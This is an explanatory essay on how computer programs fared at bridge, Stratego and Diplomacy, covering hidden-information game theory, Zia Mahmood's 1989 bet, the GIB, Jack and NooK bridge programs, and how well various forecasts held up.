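# What forecasters expected of AI at bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy, and what happened

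## The three games and what makes each hard for a computer

Contract bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy are strategy games at which computers went for decades without matching their success at chess and similar games. Programs beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, but players of those games can see the whole board. Bridge players cannot see all of one another's cards. Stratego players see where the opposing pieces are but not what they are, and Diplomacy players cannot hear what their rivals promise each other in private. Bridge also requires cooperation with a partner, and Diplomacy requires bargaining with six other people. Many players and researchers expected computers to struggle because of these features. Programs have since played strong humans at all three games, with uneven results, and a few of the earlier expectations are specific enough to check.

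### The rules

Bridge is a game for four players in two partnerships, with 13 cards each. The cards are played in rounds called tricks, in which each player plays one card and the best card wins. Before play begins, the players hold an auction, in which each in turn passes or bids. A bid is an offer to win a stated number of tricks above six, with a stated trump suit or with none. A bid of three no-trumps, for example, commits the bidder's side to winning nine of the 13 tricks. Every bid must outrank the one before it. During the auction, partners may tell each other about their cards only through their bids, so they agree beforehand on a system that gives each bid a meaning.

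The side that bids highest then has to win the tricks it promised. One of its members, the declarer, plays both of the side's hands. After the opponent on the declarer's left leads a card, the declarer's partner lays all 13 cards face up as the dummy and takes no further part. The other two players defend. Each defender sees the dummy and their own hand, and can inform the other defender only through the cards they choose to play. Bidding, declarer play and defence are separate skills, and a program may be good at one and poor at the others. Most tournaments use the duplicate form, in which several tables play the same deal and compare scores, so a side gains no advantage just from being dealt good cards.

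Stratego is a game for two on a board of 100 squares, with two small lakes in the middle. Each player has 40 pieces of various ranks and arranges them in secret before play starts. They then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece's square, both players reveal the piece involved, and the weaker one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. But the low-ranking Spy defeats the highest piece if the Spy attacks, and bombs, which cannot move, destroy most pieces that attack them. Whoever captures the enemy Flag wins.

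In Diplomacy, seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, compete for supply centres on a map. A player who controls a majority of the centres wins, and the game uses no dice. Each turn opens with private talks between pairs of players, who can make any promise without being bound by it. Then everyone writes orders for all their units, and the orders take effect simultaneously. A unit may move, hold, or support another unit, including another player's. Since a lone unit cannot dislodge an equal one, a player who wants to advance usually needs another player's support and has to decide whether to trust an offer of help. This version, with talks, is called full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press version, players exchange no messages and must infer each other's intentions from the orders alone.

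### Why hidden information changes the problem

The value of a chess position does not depend on how the pieces got there or what the players would have done in other circumstances, so a program can choose a move by looking ahead and comparing the positions that result. A program cannot simply do this in a game with hidden information (also called imperfect information), where one player knows a fact relevant to a decision and another does not. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision then depends partly on what the players would have done in circumstances that never arose, because everyone uses those hypothetical choices to guess the hidden facts.

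A simplified round of poker makes this easier to see. Ferguson and Ferguson solve its general form in *The Endgame in Poker*. Two players, Ann and Bob, each put one dollar in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and only she sees it. She can check, in which case the card determines who takes the pot, or bet another dollar. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a dollar, and then the card determines who takes it.

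Ann should always bet the winning card, but it is harder to decide how often she should bet the losing one. If she never bets it and Bob knows this, he folds whenever she bets, so she wins a dollar on her good cards, loses a dollar on her bad ones and breaks even. If she always bets it, Bob always calls, so she wins or loses two dollars each round and again breaks even. But if she bets it one time in three, a quarter of her bets are bluffs. Bob must then pay one dollar for a one-in-four chance at the three already in the pot, so calling and folding work out the same for him on average. Ann now wins an average of a third of a dollar per round whatever he does. If Bob folds to one bet in three, she can't average more than that with any strategy.

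Bluffing also makes Ann's winning card more valuable. If Bob knows that she never bluffs, the card earns her one dollar. If she bluffs at the right rate and he calls two bets in three, the same card with the same bet earns her about 1.67 dollars. She has to choose her bluffs at random, because if Bob could spot a pattern in them, he would call only the bluffs.

Ann's and Bob's strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In 1950 the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn worked out the equilibria of a three-card poker game by hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, he reported that the second player's only optimal strategy includes betting the worst card one time in three after the first player passes. Bluffing in these games follows from the arithmetic and requires no assumptions about psychology.

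Bridge players face the same dependence when they try to locate a missing card. Suppose the defenders hold four cards of a suit, including the queen and jack, and the right-hand defender plays the queen on the first round. Before any card was played, the chance that this defender held the queen alone was 6.2%, and the chance of exactly queen and jack was 6.8%. A defender with both cards could equally well have played the jack. If such defenders choose between the two at random, they play the queen only half the time, so the lone queen is nearly twice as likely as the pair. If they always play the queen, the two holdings are about equally likely. The declarer therefore cannot interpret the card without some view of how this defender behaves. The same is true of a bid, or of a bid that an opponent could have made but did not.

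Hidden information also makes it harder to look ahead. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small coin game to show why. One player sees how a coin has landed and may either sell it or play on. If they play on, the other player guesses heads or tails for a dollar. If a heads coin sells for 50 cents, and it costs 50 cents to get rid of a tails coin, the guesser should say heads 25% of the time. If the two prices are swapped, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time. The guessing stage is the same in both versions, but the right way to play it depends on the prices in a sale that did not happen. A chess program can analyse the current position without considering the options players passed up earlier, but a program that does this in the coin game gets the wrong answer.

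### How much each game hides

The amount of hidden information varies greatly from game to game. The usual comparison is with Texas hold'em poker, in which each player has two private cards, because programs mastered its two-player form before they had comparable success at Stratego.

| Situation | What a player cannot see | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em | An opponent's two private cards | 1,326 possible hands |
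| Bridge, declarer with dummy exposed | How 26 cards divide between the defenders | 10,400,600 |
| Bridge, a player in the auction | The other three hands | About 8.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Stratego, before the first move | The opponent's arrangement of 40 pieces | More than 10<sup>33</sup> |

The declarer's figure is the number of ways to choose 13 cards out of 26, but the opening lead exposes one of the defenders' cards before the dummy goes down, which halves the count to 5,200,300. For Stratego, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) give the much larger number of 10<sup>66</sup> in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. This counts every pair of setups, with 10<sup>33</sup> possible for each side, so a player who knows their own setup faces only 10<sup>33</sup> possibilities.

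These sizes matter for the methods used by the strong poker programs. Sokota and colleagues write that the most successful methods restate the game in terms of the information that all players share, and that the computation this takes grows with the amount that is hidden. A computer can easily keep track of poker's 1,326 possible hands. Ten million bridge layouts are harder to handle, but a computer can still list them, or deal itself a sample and analyse each one as if all four hands were visible, which is the double-dummy approach of the bridge program GIB. Stratego's 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements are too many to list. Its games are also long, averaging more than 380 moves against about 40 in chess, according to Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*.

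The count is still a poor measure of difficulty on its own. It leaves out how quickly hidden information is revealed. Every trick in bridge exposes four cards, while a Stratego player can keep a valuable piece out of battle for most of the game. The count also fails completely for Diplomacy, which would come last in the table because nothing on the board is hidden. A Diplomacy player doesn't know what the other six have said to each other or which orders they are about to write. These unknowns can't be counted from a fixed set, as cards can, and players can change their intentions halfway through a conversation. A program for the full-press game has to deal with this in ordinary language, as Meta's CICERO did in 2022.

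### Opponents, partners and third parties

Stratego and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game is guaranteed at least a certain average result against any opponent. Perolat and colleagues say this is why their Stratego program, DeepNash, aims at an equilibrium. The guarantee also means that a program can do without human examples. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced CICERO, notes that self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power.

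Bridge is zero-sum between its two sides, but each side consists of two people who hold different cards and cannot communicate privately. To see why this matters, suppose two teammates each pick heads or tails while an opponent names one of the two, and the team scores when both teammates pick the same side and the opponent names the other. If the teammates could both follow a single coin toss that the opponent can't see, they would score half the time. If each has to toss a separate coin, they agree only half the time and score a quarter of the time. But if the opponent had to announce a strategy first, the teammates could score at least half the time even without a shared coin. The minimax theorem says that the order of commitment makes no such difference in a two-player zero-sum game. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out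 that team games have no such theorem.

Teammates can recover the loss by agreeing on a joint plan, chosen at random, before play begins. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies...* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) studies this arrangement and gives the two defenders in bridge as an example. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the game grows. Even finding the team's best reply to an opponent whose strategy never changes is hard. These results are a weak basis for predicting how well computers would play bridge, because they concern perfect play in the worst case, and human defenders do not play perfectly either.

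The guarantee also fails with three or more independent players. Facebook AI, in its account of the poker program Pluribus, illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. With three players on a clock face, one equilibrium places them at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another at 10, 2 and 6. If the first player follows the first arrangement and the second player follows the second, they end up at 12 and 2, which is too close together, although each has correctly played their part in an equilibrium. Pluribus still beat professionals at six-player poker, so a program can play well in a game that lacks the guarantee.

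Diplomacy players also need allies. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several humans, even without dialogue, because it had learned habits that did not match human allies' expectations. Bridge has a milder form of this problem. Two copies of one program can share a bidding system that no human would understand, which is a problem only when one of them has to partner a person.

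### Dated forecasts and general remarks

People have called all three games hard for computers, but most of these statements are not forecasts. Calling a game deep, human or a great challenge doesn't predict what a program will or won't do by a given date, so a later reader can't mark it right or wrong. A bet on a match comes close to a forecast because it has to define what counts as losing. The bridge champion Zia Mahmood offered such a bet against bridge programs.

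Kuhn's paper shows how easy it is to confuse the two. He rejects the general belief that the psychological side of poker puts it beyond mathematics. He writes that real poker is "far too complex a game to permit a complete analysis at present", and adds that the obstacle is computation. He was describing 1950 and made no claim about later decades, so he is not refuted by the fact that computers have since essentially solved one two-player form of Texas hold'em.

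Remarks by the builders of a successful program need a different kind of caution. Perolat and colleagues call Stratego "a grand challenge for the field of AI for decades" in the paper that announces DeepNash's expert-level results. They wrote this after they had succeeded, when they had every reason to stress how hard the problem had been, so it is not evidence of what anyone in 2000 or 2010 expected by 2022. The description may well be fair, since earlier Stratego programs played at an amateur's level.

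## Zia Mahmood's bet and the GIB program, 1989 to 2006

### The million-pound offer

By May 1989 Zia Mahmood, a Pakistani whom many regarded as the best bridge player in the world, had offered £1 million of his own money to anyone who could produce a computer that beat him. Wignail's *Can computers play bridge?*, published in the New Zealand newspaper The Press on 30 May, reported that he made the offer in an interview with a British Sunday paper, in high spirits after winning a televised game against some of the world's best players. Tech Monitor's news report said that he made it on a BBC television programme and that the computer had to beat both him and his partner.

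Mahmood's bet carried little risk against the programs of the day. Tech Monitor reported that many bridge players thought the best programs were scarcely a match for an average club player. The writer found this odd in a game with so many rules of thumb, but considered judgement and psychology "near impossible to duplicate on a computer". When asked about bridge programs in 1994, Bob Hamman, a seven-time winner of the world team championship, replied, "They would have to improve to be hopeless." Ginsberg (2011) quotes the remark in *GIB*, his 2001 account of his own bridge program.

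Derek Rimington, an English expert and computer programmer, tried a computer on a few deals from Mahmood's televised game. On one, Mahmood had failed by a trick in six spades, and the computer bid six diamonds, which can be made. On another, it defeated a contract that the human defenders had failed to beat. It did worse as declarer, missing a line of play that the English international Tony Forrester had found. Rimington concluded that Mahmood might have to be very careful, while Wignail doubted that the challenge would ever take place. Three selected deals are weak evidence. They were also misleading, since declarer play became the programs' strongest skill and bidding and defence their weakest.

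Bridge players measure differences in skill in International Match Points (IMPs). A sliding scale converts the difference between two tables' scores on a deal into IMPs, so that one freak result can't decide a whole match. Ginsberg puts the gap between an average club player and an expert at about 1.5 IMPs per deal, and between an expert and the very best at another 0.5. Luck matters far more than either gap on a single deal, where the standard deviation is about 5.5 IMPs.

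These figures show a weakness in the bet as a forecast, because neither early report gives the match's length or a closing date. Suppose Mahmood's side was two IMPs per deal better than a program of club standard. The program would win less than 1% of matches over 64 deals, but about 9% over 14 deals. With £1 million at stake, a 9% chance of losing could have made this a poor bet even if Mahmood was right about the programs.

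He later withdrew the offer, but the exact date is unclear. The Spectator's *Bridge* (2017) says that Mahmood bet 25 years earlier, which would be 1992, that computers would never beat a team of his choosing. That date is wrong, because the bet was already reported in 1989, and the 1989 reports mention no such team. *Bridge* also says he withdrew four years after making the bet, because programs were already exceeding expectations and nobody knew how fast they would improve. Counting from the real offer gives 1993, and counting from the mistaken date gives 1996. The later year fits the stated reason better, since Hamman was still scoffing in 1994 and Matthew Ginsberg had published the fast search method behind GIB by 1996. In either case, Mahmood withdrew before GIB had played in a serious tournament, so BBO's *Talking cards with Zia Mahmood* (2021) is wrong to call it a bet against GIB.

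### How GIB chose a card

Most earlier programs imitated human technique by trying to recognise which standard manoeuvre a deal called for and then carrying it out. Ginsberg, a computer scientist at the University of Oregon and a strong player, relied on calculation instead. He called his program GIB, for "Goren in a Box", after the American bridge teacher Charles Goren (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). The basic idea for its method came from a paper by the computer-games author David Levy. The Chessprogramming wiki's *1st Computer Olympiad* lists the paper under 1989 as "The Million Pound Bridge Problem", so Mahmood's offer seems to have prompted the method that later made bridge programs respectable.

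GIB begins each decision by generating a sample of complete deals, usually 50. It keeps the visible cards in place and distributes the rest at random, within the limits set by the auction. If an opponent's bid promised at least five spades, that opponent gets at least five spades in every deal. GIB then runs its own bidding program on the sampled hands and discards any deal on which the program would not have made the players' actual bids. This assumes that GIB has an accurate model of the opponents' bidding system.

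The cards already played also carry information, but working out what every player would have done at every earlier turn of every sampled deal would take too long. GIB weights the deals instead. Suppose a defender has just played a low card, and the analysis indicates that this would usually have been a mistake if the defender held the king. GIB then gives less weight to the deals in which that defender holds the king. This inference, like the one from the queen dropped on the first round of a suit, depends on an assumption about how defenders behave.

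For each card it could play, GIB then solves every sampled deal double-dummy, as if all four hands were visible and nobody made a mistake. It plays the card m that maximises the sum of w<sub>d</sub> × s(m, d) over the sampled deals d, where s(m, d) is the score after playing m on deal d and w<sub>d</sub> is the weight of that deal. If a heart makes the contract on 31 of 50 equally weighted deals and a spade on 27, GIB plays the heart.

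One decision can require several hundred double-dummy solutions, so the solver has to be fast. Ginsberg sped it up with partition search, which stores one result for a whole family of positions. If the solver finds that only the ace, king and queen of spades win tricks by their rank in some ending, the result must be the same however the lower cards are swapped around, so it doesn't need to analyse those variants. According to a formula Ginsberg fitted to his test deals, partition search reduces a search of a million positions to about 57,000. The solver could solve a full 52-card deal in about a second on the computers of the time.

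### The delayed guess

The method's weakness is that it solves each sampled deal separately. Suppose dummy has the ace, jack and 2 of a suit, declarer has the king, 10 and 3, and one of the defenders has the queen. If the queen is on declarer's left, declarer can win all three tricks by leading the 3 and playing dummy's jack unless the queen appears. If the queen is on the right, declarer can do the same by leading the 2 from dummy and playing the 10 unless the queen appears. A declarer who guesses wrong loses one of the three tricks to the queen.

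Suppose declarer could also play other suits first and force a defender to lead this one. This suit then yields three tricks wherever the queen is. If the queen is equally likely to be in either position and declarer learns nothing by delaying, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Tricks if queen is on the left | Tricks if queen is on the right | Average from the solver | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
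| Play the left defender for the queen now | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Play the right defender for the queen now | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Play another suit and guess later | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Force a defender to lead the suit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The error is in the third row, where the solver scores the delay at three tricks every time because it later plays for the queen on whichever side holds it in each deal. A real declarer has to follow one plan without knowing where the queen is. Since the delayed guess and the forced lead have the same score, GIB chooses between them at random and passes up a guaranteed extra trick half the time.

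*The State of Automated Bridge Play* (Bethe, 2010) calls this error strategy fusion. A bigger sample doesn't help, because every deal in it contributes the same mistake. The error also means that GIB never plays a card to find out where the queen is, since the solver already has that information at the next turn. Putting off a decision sometimes gives GIB useful information by accident, but a good declarer would plan to get more.

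By 2001 Ginsberg had changed how GIB calculates declarer play. The new version looks for a single plan that makes the contract on as many of the sampled deals as possible. It takes the deals one at a time and adds each to a list if some plan succeeds on both that deal and every deal already listed. The result depends on the order of the deals, so GIB repeats the procedure with the rejected deals moved nearer the front. In the example above, a delay followed by a guess succeeds only on the deals with the queen on the guessed side, while the forced lead succeeds on every deal, so GIB now prefers the forced lead.

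Ginsberg tested both versions on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 problems in declarer play, which rearranges the defenders' cards after a mistake so that the mistake always defeats the contract. The original version solved 100 problems and the new one solved 163, while the rival program Bridge Baron solved 33. But in matches between the two versions, the new one gained only about 0.1 IMPs per deal. Problem composers look for deals on which a declarer has to combine several chances, and the flaw seldom does as much damage on ordinary deals. The new version also still assumed, unrealistically, that the defenders play as if they could see every card.

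### Bidding by simulation

GIB's bidding relied on about 3,000 rules that defined the meanings of bids and suggested what to bid. When several bids were plausible, GIB generated a sample of hands consistent with the auction so far. It used the rules to predict how the auction would continue after each candidate bid, solved the final contract double-dummy, and chose the bid with the best average result. Ginsberg took the idea from human experts, who often settle close decisions by imagining how the auction and play might go.

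The simulation could also amplify mistakes in the rules. If the rules contain a foolish response to an opposing bid of seven diamonds, a program that simply follows them will rarely make the mistake, because hardly anyone bids seven diamonds. But GIB's simulation predicts that the opponents will respond foolishly whenever GIB makes the bid, so GIB bids seven diamonds far too often. Cautious rules make a partnership of two GIBs bid too high, because each predicts that the other will bid cautiously and bids more to compensate.

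GIB could calculate more reliably in card play than in bidding, because the rules determine exactly which card wins a trick. In the auction, it had to predict the other three players' bids from an incomplete list of bidding rules. Ginsberg judged GIB's bidding much better than that of earlier programs but below expert standard.

### GIB's results against programs and people

Seven programs played in the 1998 World Computer Bridge Championship in Chicago. Each played all the others in 10-deal matches, and the top four went on to semifinals and a final. GIB won every match. *The 1998 World Computer Bridge Championships* (Whittaker, 1998) reports that it beat the German program Q-Plus in the final by 181 IMPs to 118. Whittaker, who helped to develop a rival program, counts 54 deals in the final and Ginsberg counts 64, but both give a margin of 63 IMPs. If the two programs were equally strong,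 GIB would win by that much only 6 to 8% of the time. Q-Plus's developer told Whittaker that GIB had gained many of its IMPs in the bidding, although everyone had expected its card play to make the difference.

GIB also won the separate bidding contest. The programs bid 20 hands that experts had already played in a strong human event, and a score of zero meant matching the experts. GIB scored +2 IMPs, and Whittaker's program came second with −30. Ginsberg did not take this as proof that GIB bid like an expert. Luck could easily move a score by 25 IMPs over 20 deals, and he thought GIB had been fortunate to get problems its rules covered.

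Its best-known result against people came later that year, at the human world championships in Lille. The par contest there set 12 extremely hard problems in declarer play, which the Swiss expert Pietro Bernasconi had taken years to devise. Each competitor sat at a computer and saw the auction, their own hand and dummy. GIB led at halfway and finished 12th. In *Last chance*, Robson (1998), who came eighth, counts 35 human players, while Ginsberg gives a field of 34. By either count, GIB finished ahead of about two-thirds of the human players, who were some of the best card players in the world. The test involved no bidding, defence or partner. Competitors lost points for slow play, which helped GIB slightly.

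GIB also played a complete match against Mahmood in 1998. Two copies of the program played 14 deals on the internet against Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, who later won the par contest. The humans won by 6.4 IMPs. On one deal, good defense by the two GIBs beat Rosenberg's contract by two tricks.

The 6.4-IMP margin is almost no evidence of how GIB compared with Mahmood and Rosenberg, because luck over 14 deals has a standard deviation of about 21 IMPs. If the two men had been one IMP per deal better than GIB, the largest advantage Ginsberg's scale allows between a world-class pair and one somewhat below expert level, their expected winning margin would have been only 14 IMPs. An advantage of that size would take about 120 deals to reach two standard deviations, and an advantage of half an IMP per deal would take nearly 500. Ginsberg called the match extremely short and thought GIB had been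 luckier. Early versions of GIB also played thousands of deals against ordinary members of the internet club OKbridge, where GIB's rating was about average.

### What people predicted

GIB's early success led to bold forecasts. In 1997 Chip Martel, a world champion and computer scientist, told Ginsberg he expected GIB to be the best bridge player in the world in about 2003. Ginsberg repeated this in 2001 and wrote that the work was "roughly on schedule". In 1997 he had also told Peterson that GIB was the first expert-level bridge program. According to Robson, Ginsberg said after the par contest that it had been the human race's last chance to beat a computer.

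Martel's forecast was wrong. By 2003 GIB was no longer even the champion among programs, because the Dutch program Jack won the computer title every year from 2001 to 2004. Ginsberg's remark about the last chance is harder to judge. It may have been showmanship. It was badly premature as a claim about bridge as a whole, but not absurd as a claim about declarer problems alone, since his improved version of GIB later solved 11 of the 12 par problems.

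Whittaker's 1998 forecast was more careful. He expected computers to overtake even the best human declarers before long in contracts that demand technique, but thought the complexity of bidding, deception by both sides and the human feel for what is happening at the table would keep people ahead "at least for a while". That was still roughly the position twelve years later, when Bethe described the best programs as expert card players and computer bidding as a work in progress. Whittaker had considered the parts of the game separately, whereas Martel's date was plausible only if bidding and defence would improve as quickly as declarer play had.

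### Jack against seven Dutch pairs

The most informative matches against people in these years took place in April and May 2005, and reports of them appeared until February 2006. Jack's developers invited seven strong Dutch pairs to play 28 deals each against the program. Six of the pairs competed at the top level in the Netherlands, and one pair, Ton Bakkeren and Huub Bertens, belonged to the team that won the European open championship shortly afterwards. The developers chose the deals at random from old matches in the second-highest Dutch league and scored each result against an average for the deal, so no second table had to replay it. Two assistants sat at the table and made the bids and plays that appeared on Jack's screen.

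*Humans versus Jack (3)* (2005) gives the scores of the first six matches, and *Humans versus Jack (4)* (2006) adds the score of the last. Wim Heemskerk, one of Jack's developers, wrote both reports for the Dutch bridge magazine IMP.

| Opponents | Jack's IMPs | Opponents' IMPs |
|---|---|---|
| Kreijns and Van der Kam | 74 | 53 |
| Janssen and Top | 43 | 51 |
| Van Cleeff and Kroes | 61 | 46 |
| Felten and Van Valen | 43 | 60 |
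| Bakkeren and Bertens | 67 | 32 |
| Ramondt and Westra | 45 | 53 |
| Nab and Paulissen | 26 | 90 |
| Total | 359 | 385 |

The humans won four matches and Jack won three. Over 196 deals the difference was 26 IMPs, or 0.13 per deal, which is much too small to establish that either side was better. Most of the human players had almost never played against a computer, which may have helped Jack. Paul Felten lost one contract by calling for the wrong card from dummy.

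The seventh match is different, because a margin of 64 IMPs over 28 deals is hard to put down to luck. Gert-Jan Paulissen had spent several years working on another bridge program and knew how such programs interpret bids. Jack's programmers had set it to treat the opponents' early bids and opening leads as almost completely reliable. If the settings specified that a bid showed 15 to 17 points, Jack at first considered only hands in that range. (Players count four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack.)

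On one deal Paulissen bid one no-trump between two opposing bids with about 20 points, which is sound expert practice, and then played in three no-trumps. Jack, defending, calculated that the contract would fail by several tricks. Its partner led the queen of hearts, and Jack held the ace. Taking the trick would have forced an immediate choice between continuing hearts and switching to spades, so Jack played low to postpone it. That blocked the suit and let Paulissen make his contract, and Jack lost 17 IMPs. Jack lost 11 IMPs on another deal by drawing too strong an inference from an opening lead, and 4 on a third by interpreting a bid too literally.

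The 17-IMP deal combines two weaknesses of the sampling method. If the real hand falls outside the range the programmers allowed, no sampled deal can resemble it, and a faster computer would only analyse the wrong deals more thoroughly. Jack's delayed decision also looks like the delayed guess in GIB, though Heemskerk doesn't use that term. He estimated that Jack would have lost by about 32 IMPs instead of 64 if its team had entered the correct meanings of the bids and leads on these three deals. A human player could have asked about those meanings at the table, but the team had decided beforehand not to ask for Jack.

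### The claim of parity by 2005

In a table of how well computers play various games, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rates them "Equal to the best" at bridge and explains that software had reached parity with the best human players by 2005 (*Superintelligence*, 2014). Jack's matches that year are the nearest thing to evidence for this, but they support only the narrower claim that Jack was human-level compared with a particular group of strong Dutch pairs, most of them unprepared, over 196 deals. The one pair who knew how to exploit a program won easily.

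Jack's own developer rated it lower than Bostrom did. In IMP's *Humans versus Jack (1)* (2005), Heemskerk estimated that slightly more than 500 of the 100,000 members of the Dutch bridge federation could play Jack on roughly equal terms. That estimate puts Jack far above the ordinary club player but below the best in the world. *Bridge and computers*, a 2006 article on Jack's website, treats the result as a sign that people would soon have to take Jack seriously.

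Others who followed the programs closely reached similar conclusions. In *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship*, Alvin Levy (2005), who organised the computer championship, compared the programs with human players who had held the same cards at that year's world championships. On one deal the best human teams took fewer than nine tricks in seven of 15 spade contracts, while the programs did so in only one of six. Yet he called bidding and defence the programs' weakest areas and wrote that they would "eventually" rival the experts. He explained that defence was harder to program because one of the two hands a defender cannot see belongs to their partner. The bridge writer Richard Pavlicek tried several programs on his monthly bidding and play problems from 2001 to 2006 and concluded that they had not reached human levels.

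Later assessments don't support the claim either. Bethe wrote in 2010 that researchers had yet to produce a consistent expert-level player, and The Spectator's columnist still rated computer bridge below world class in 2017. In March 2022, when headlines announced that the French program NooK had beaten human champions, the poker researcher Noam Brown objected that NooK had not bid at all. Fortune (2022) quotes him as saying that "Bridge remains an unsolved challenge for A.I."

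## NooK's 2022 bridge match and bridge programs since

### Expectations after Go

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best of all, by three games to none. Some bridge players asked whether their game would be next. In *Silicon versus carbon* (2023), an article in the bulletin of the Gold Coast Congress, an Australian bridge tournament, an unnamed writer guessed that a deep learning system would beat the best human players in "significantly less than 20 years". The bulletin is from February 2023, but the article describes Ke Jie's defeat as recent, so the forecast must date from 2017 and runs to the mid-2030s.

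The writer argued from precedent. Sceptics had wrongly thought that chess required human judgement, and then that Go did. The intervals also seemed to be shrinking. The writer counted 54 years from Alan Turing's paper on computer chess to Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov, and 20 more to AlphaGo. But the article dates Turing's paper to 1953 and Deep Blue's win to 1997, which are 44 years apart.

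The article also outlines a program in which one neural network would suggest plausible bids and plays, and another would estimate how likely each contract was to succeed when declarer cannot see the hidden cards. This would end the reliance on double-dummy results that had held GIB back. The writer treats hidden cards mainly as a reason to search more possibilities, and does not consider how two partners would agree on what their bids mean.

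Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and a keen bridge player, was more sceptical. BridgeBum's *Bill Gates*, a page on a bridge reference site, credits him with calling bridge "one of the last games in which the computer is not better". The page footnotes every other Gates quotation but not this one, and it gives no date. The date matters because the remark describes the state of play when he made it and is not a forecast. It would have been unsurprising in 2000, when Go programs also lost to good players, and more striking after 2017.

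Gates made a similar forecast that can be dated to 2002. CBS News' *Bill Gates Vs The Computer* reports that he told journalists at the World Bridge Championships he could probably beat the best bridge software himself, and that he saw "no imminent prospect of bridge software being able to play at human levels". The date comes from the story's reference to the Salt Lake City Winter Olympics as having taken place the previous winter.

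He underrated the programs of the day. Four years earlier, GIB had finished ahead of about two-thirds of an expert field on declarer problems. Bob Hamman, speaking at the same event, called Gates "a talented amateur". Whether the forecast failed depends on which humans he had in mind. Jack nearly matched strong Dutch pairs only three years later, but that was not a win over the best players in the world.

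### How NooK worked and what it did in Paris

In March 2022, newspapers reported that a computer had beaten world champions at bridge. *Bridge to Explainable AI* credits the program, NooK, to Jean-Baptiste Fantun, Véronique Ventos and their colleagues at the French company NukkAI.

NooK combined neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, with older, rule-based techniques that work with explicit statements. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, calls this approach neurosymbolic. The main rule-based technique was probabilistic inductive logic programming. According to Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, Stephen Muggleton and his group at Imperial College London developed it over twenty years.

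An inductive logic program takes examples and background facts and looks for general if-then rules that account for the examples. A probabilistic one also attaches a probability to each rule. For example, a bridge rule might be that a defender who plays a high card and then a low one in a suit started with an even number of cards in that suit four times out of five. A program could combine many such rules to estimate what the defenders hold. NukkAI's researchers also used a form of Monte Carlo search, which judges a move by sampling many ways play could continue. Vanian takes these details from the company's earlier papers, so they may not match the program that played in Paris.

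The test lasted two days. Eight world champions played 800 deals, 100 each, always as declarer in three no-trumps. Their opponents were two bridge robots that had won many computer competitions but were much weaker than champion humans. NooK played the same deals in the same contract against the same robots. The organisers divided the deals into 80 sets of ten, and NooK had the better score in 67 of them.

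If NooK and the champions had been equally good, the chance of NooK winning at least 67 of the 80 sets would have been about one in three billion, so luck can't explain the result. GIB's 14 deals against Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg had shown almost nothing about who was better. The Paris test was much more informative, partly because it was longer and partly because NooK and the champions had the same cards, contract and opponents, which removed much of the luck.

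### What the result leaves out

The same controls made the test narrow. NooK did not bid, defend or cooperate with a partner. Declarer play had been bridge programs' best skill since the 1990s, and the test covered only part of it. In a no-trump contract, declarer never has to decide when to draw the opponents' trumps or how to use their own. Because the contract was fixed, declarer could also learn very little from the auction about where the high cards were.

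The poker researcher Noam Brown objected that the match left out the auction, which he called "the hardest part!" Vanian also quotes him saying that NooK had not played with people, and that adaptable humans are much harder to play with than a fixed program. The fixed opponents cast some doubt on the result itself, whereas the missing auction only limits what the result covers.

A defender who always plays the same card from the same holding gives information away. If a robot holding only the queen and jack of a suit always plays the queen first, declarer can infer from a first-round jack that the other defender has the queen, barring a deliberately deceptive play. A human defender who varied the choice would leave declarer guessing. Robots may also repeat the same mistakes, and a declarer who knows those mistakes can encourage them.

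A program could learn hundreds of such habits by practising against the same robots, which a champion could not do in 100 deals. If NooK trained this way, some of its margin came from knowing these particular defenders. Repeating the test with human defenders, or with robots that NooK had never played against, would show how much of the margin did.

There is some evidence that beating robots is a separate skill. Josh Rosenbluth finished first of 2,066 players in an American championship event played with robots in February 2026. In *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual* (Jessy, 2026), he says that he had only modest results until he adopted strategies "that work specifically against robots, in both bidding and play". He could then compete with world-class players who were far better than him in games between humans. One winner's account is weak evidence, and Rosenbluth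 also credits luck. But Gert-Jan Paulissen had similarly beaten Jack in the Dutch matches by knowing how programs interpret bids.

The people behind NooK claimed less than the headlines did. Brogan, writing for Imperial, notes that the tournament omitted bidding and says bidding is the next project. Muggleton called the result "a fundamental breakthrough in the application of white box AI", meaning AI whose reasoning people can follow. His group had developed the technique, so he was not a neutral judge. The tournament compared scores and did not check whether anybody could follow NooK's explanations, so it does not directly support the claim about reasoning.

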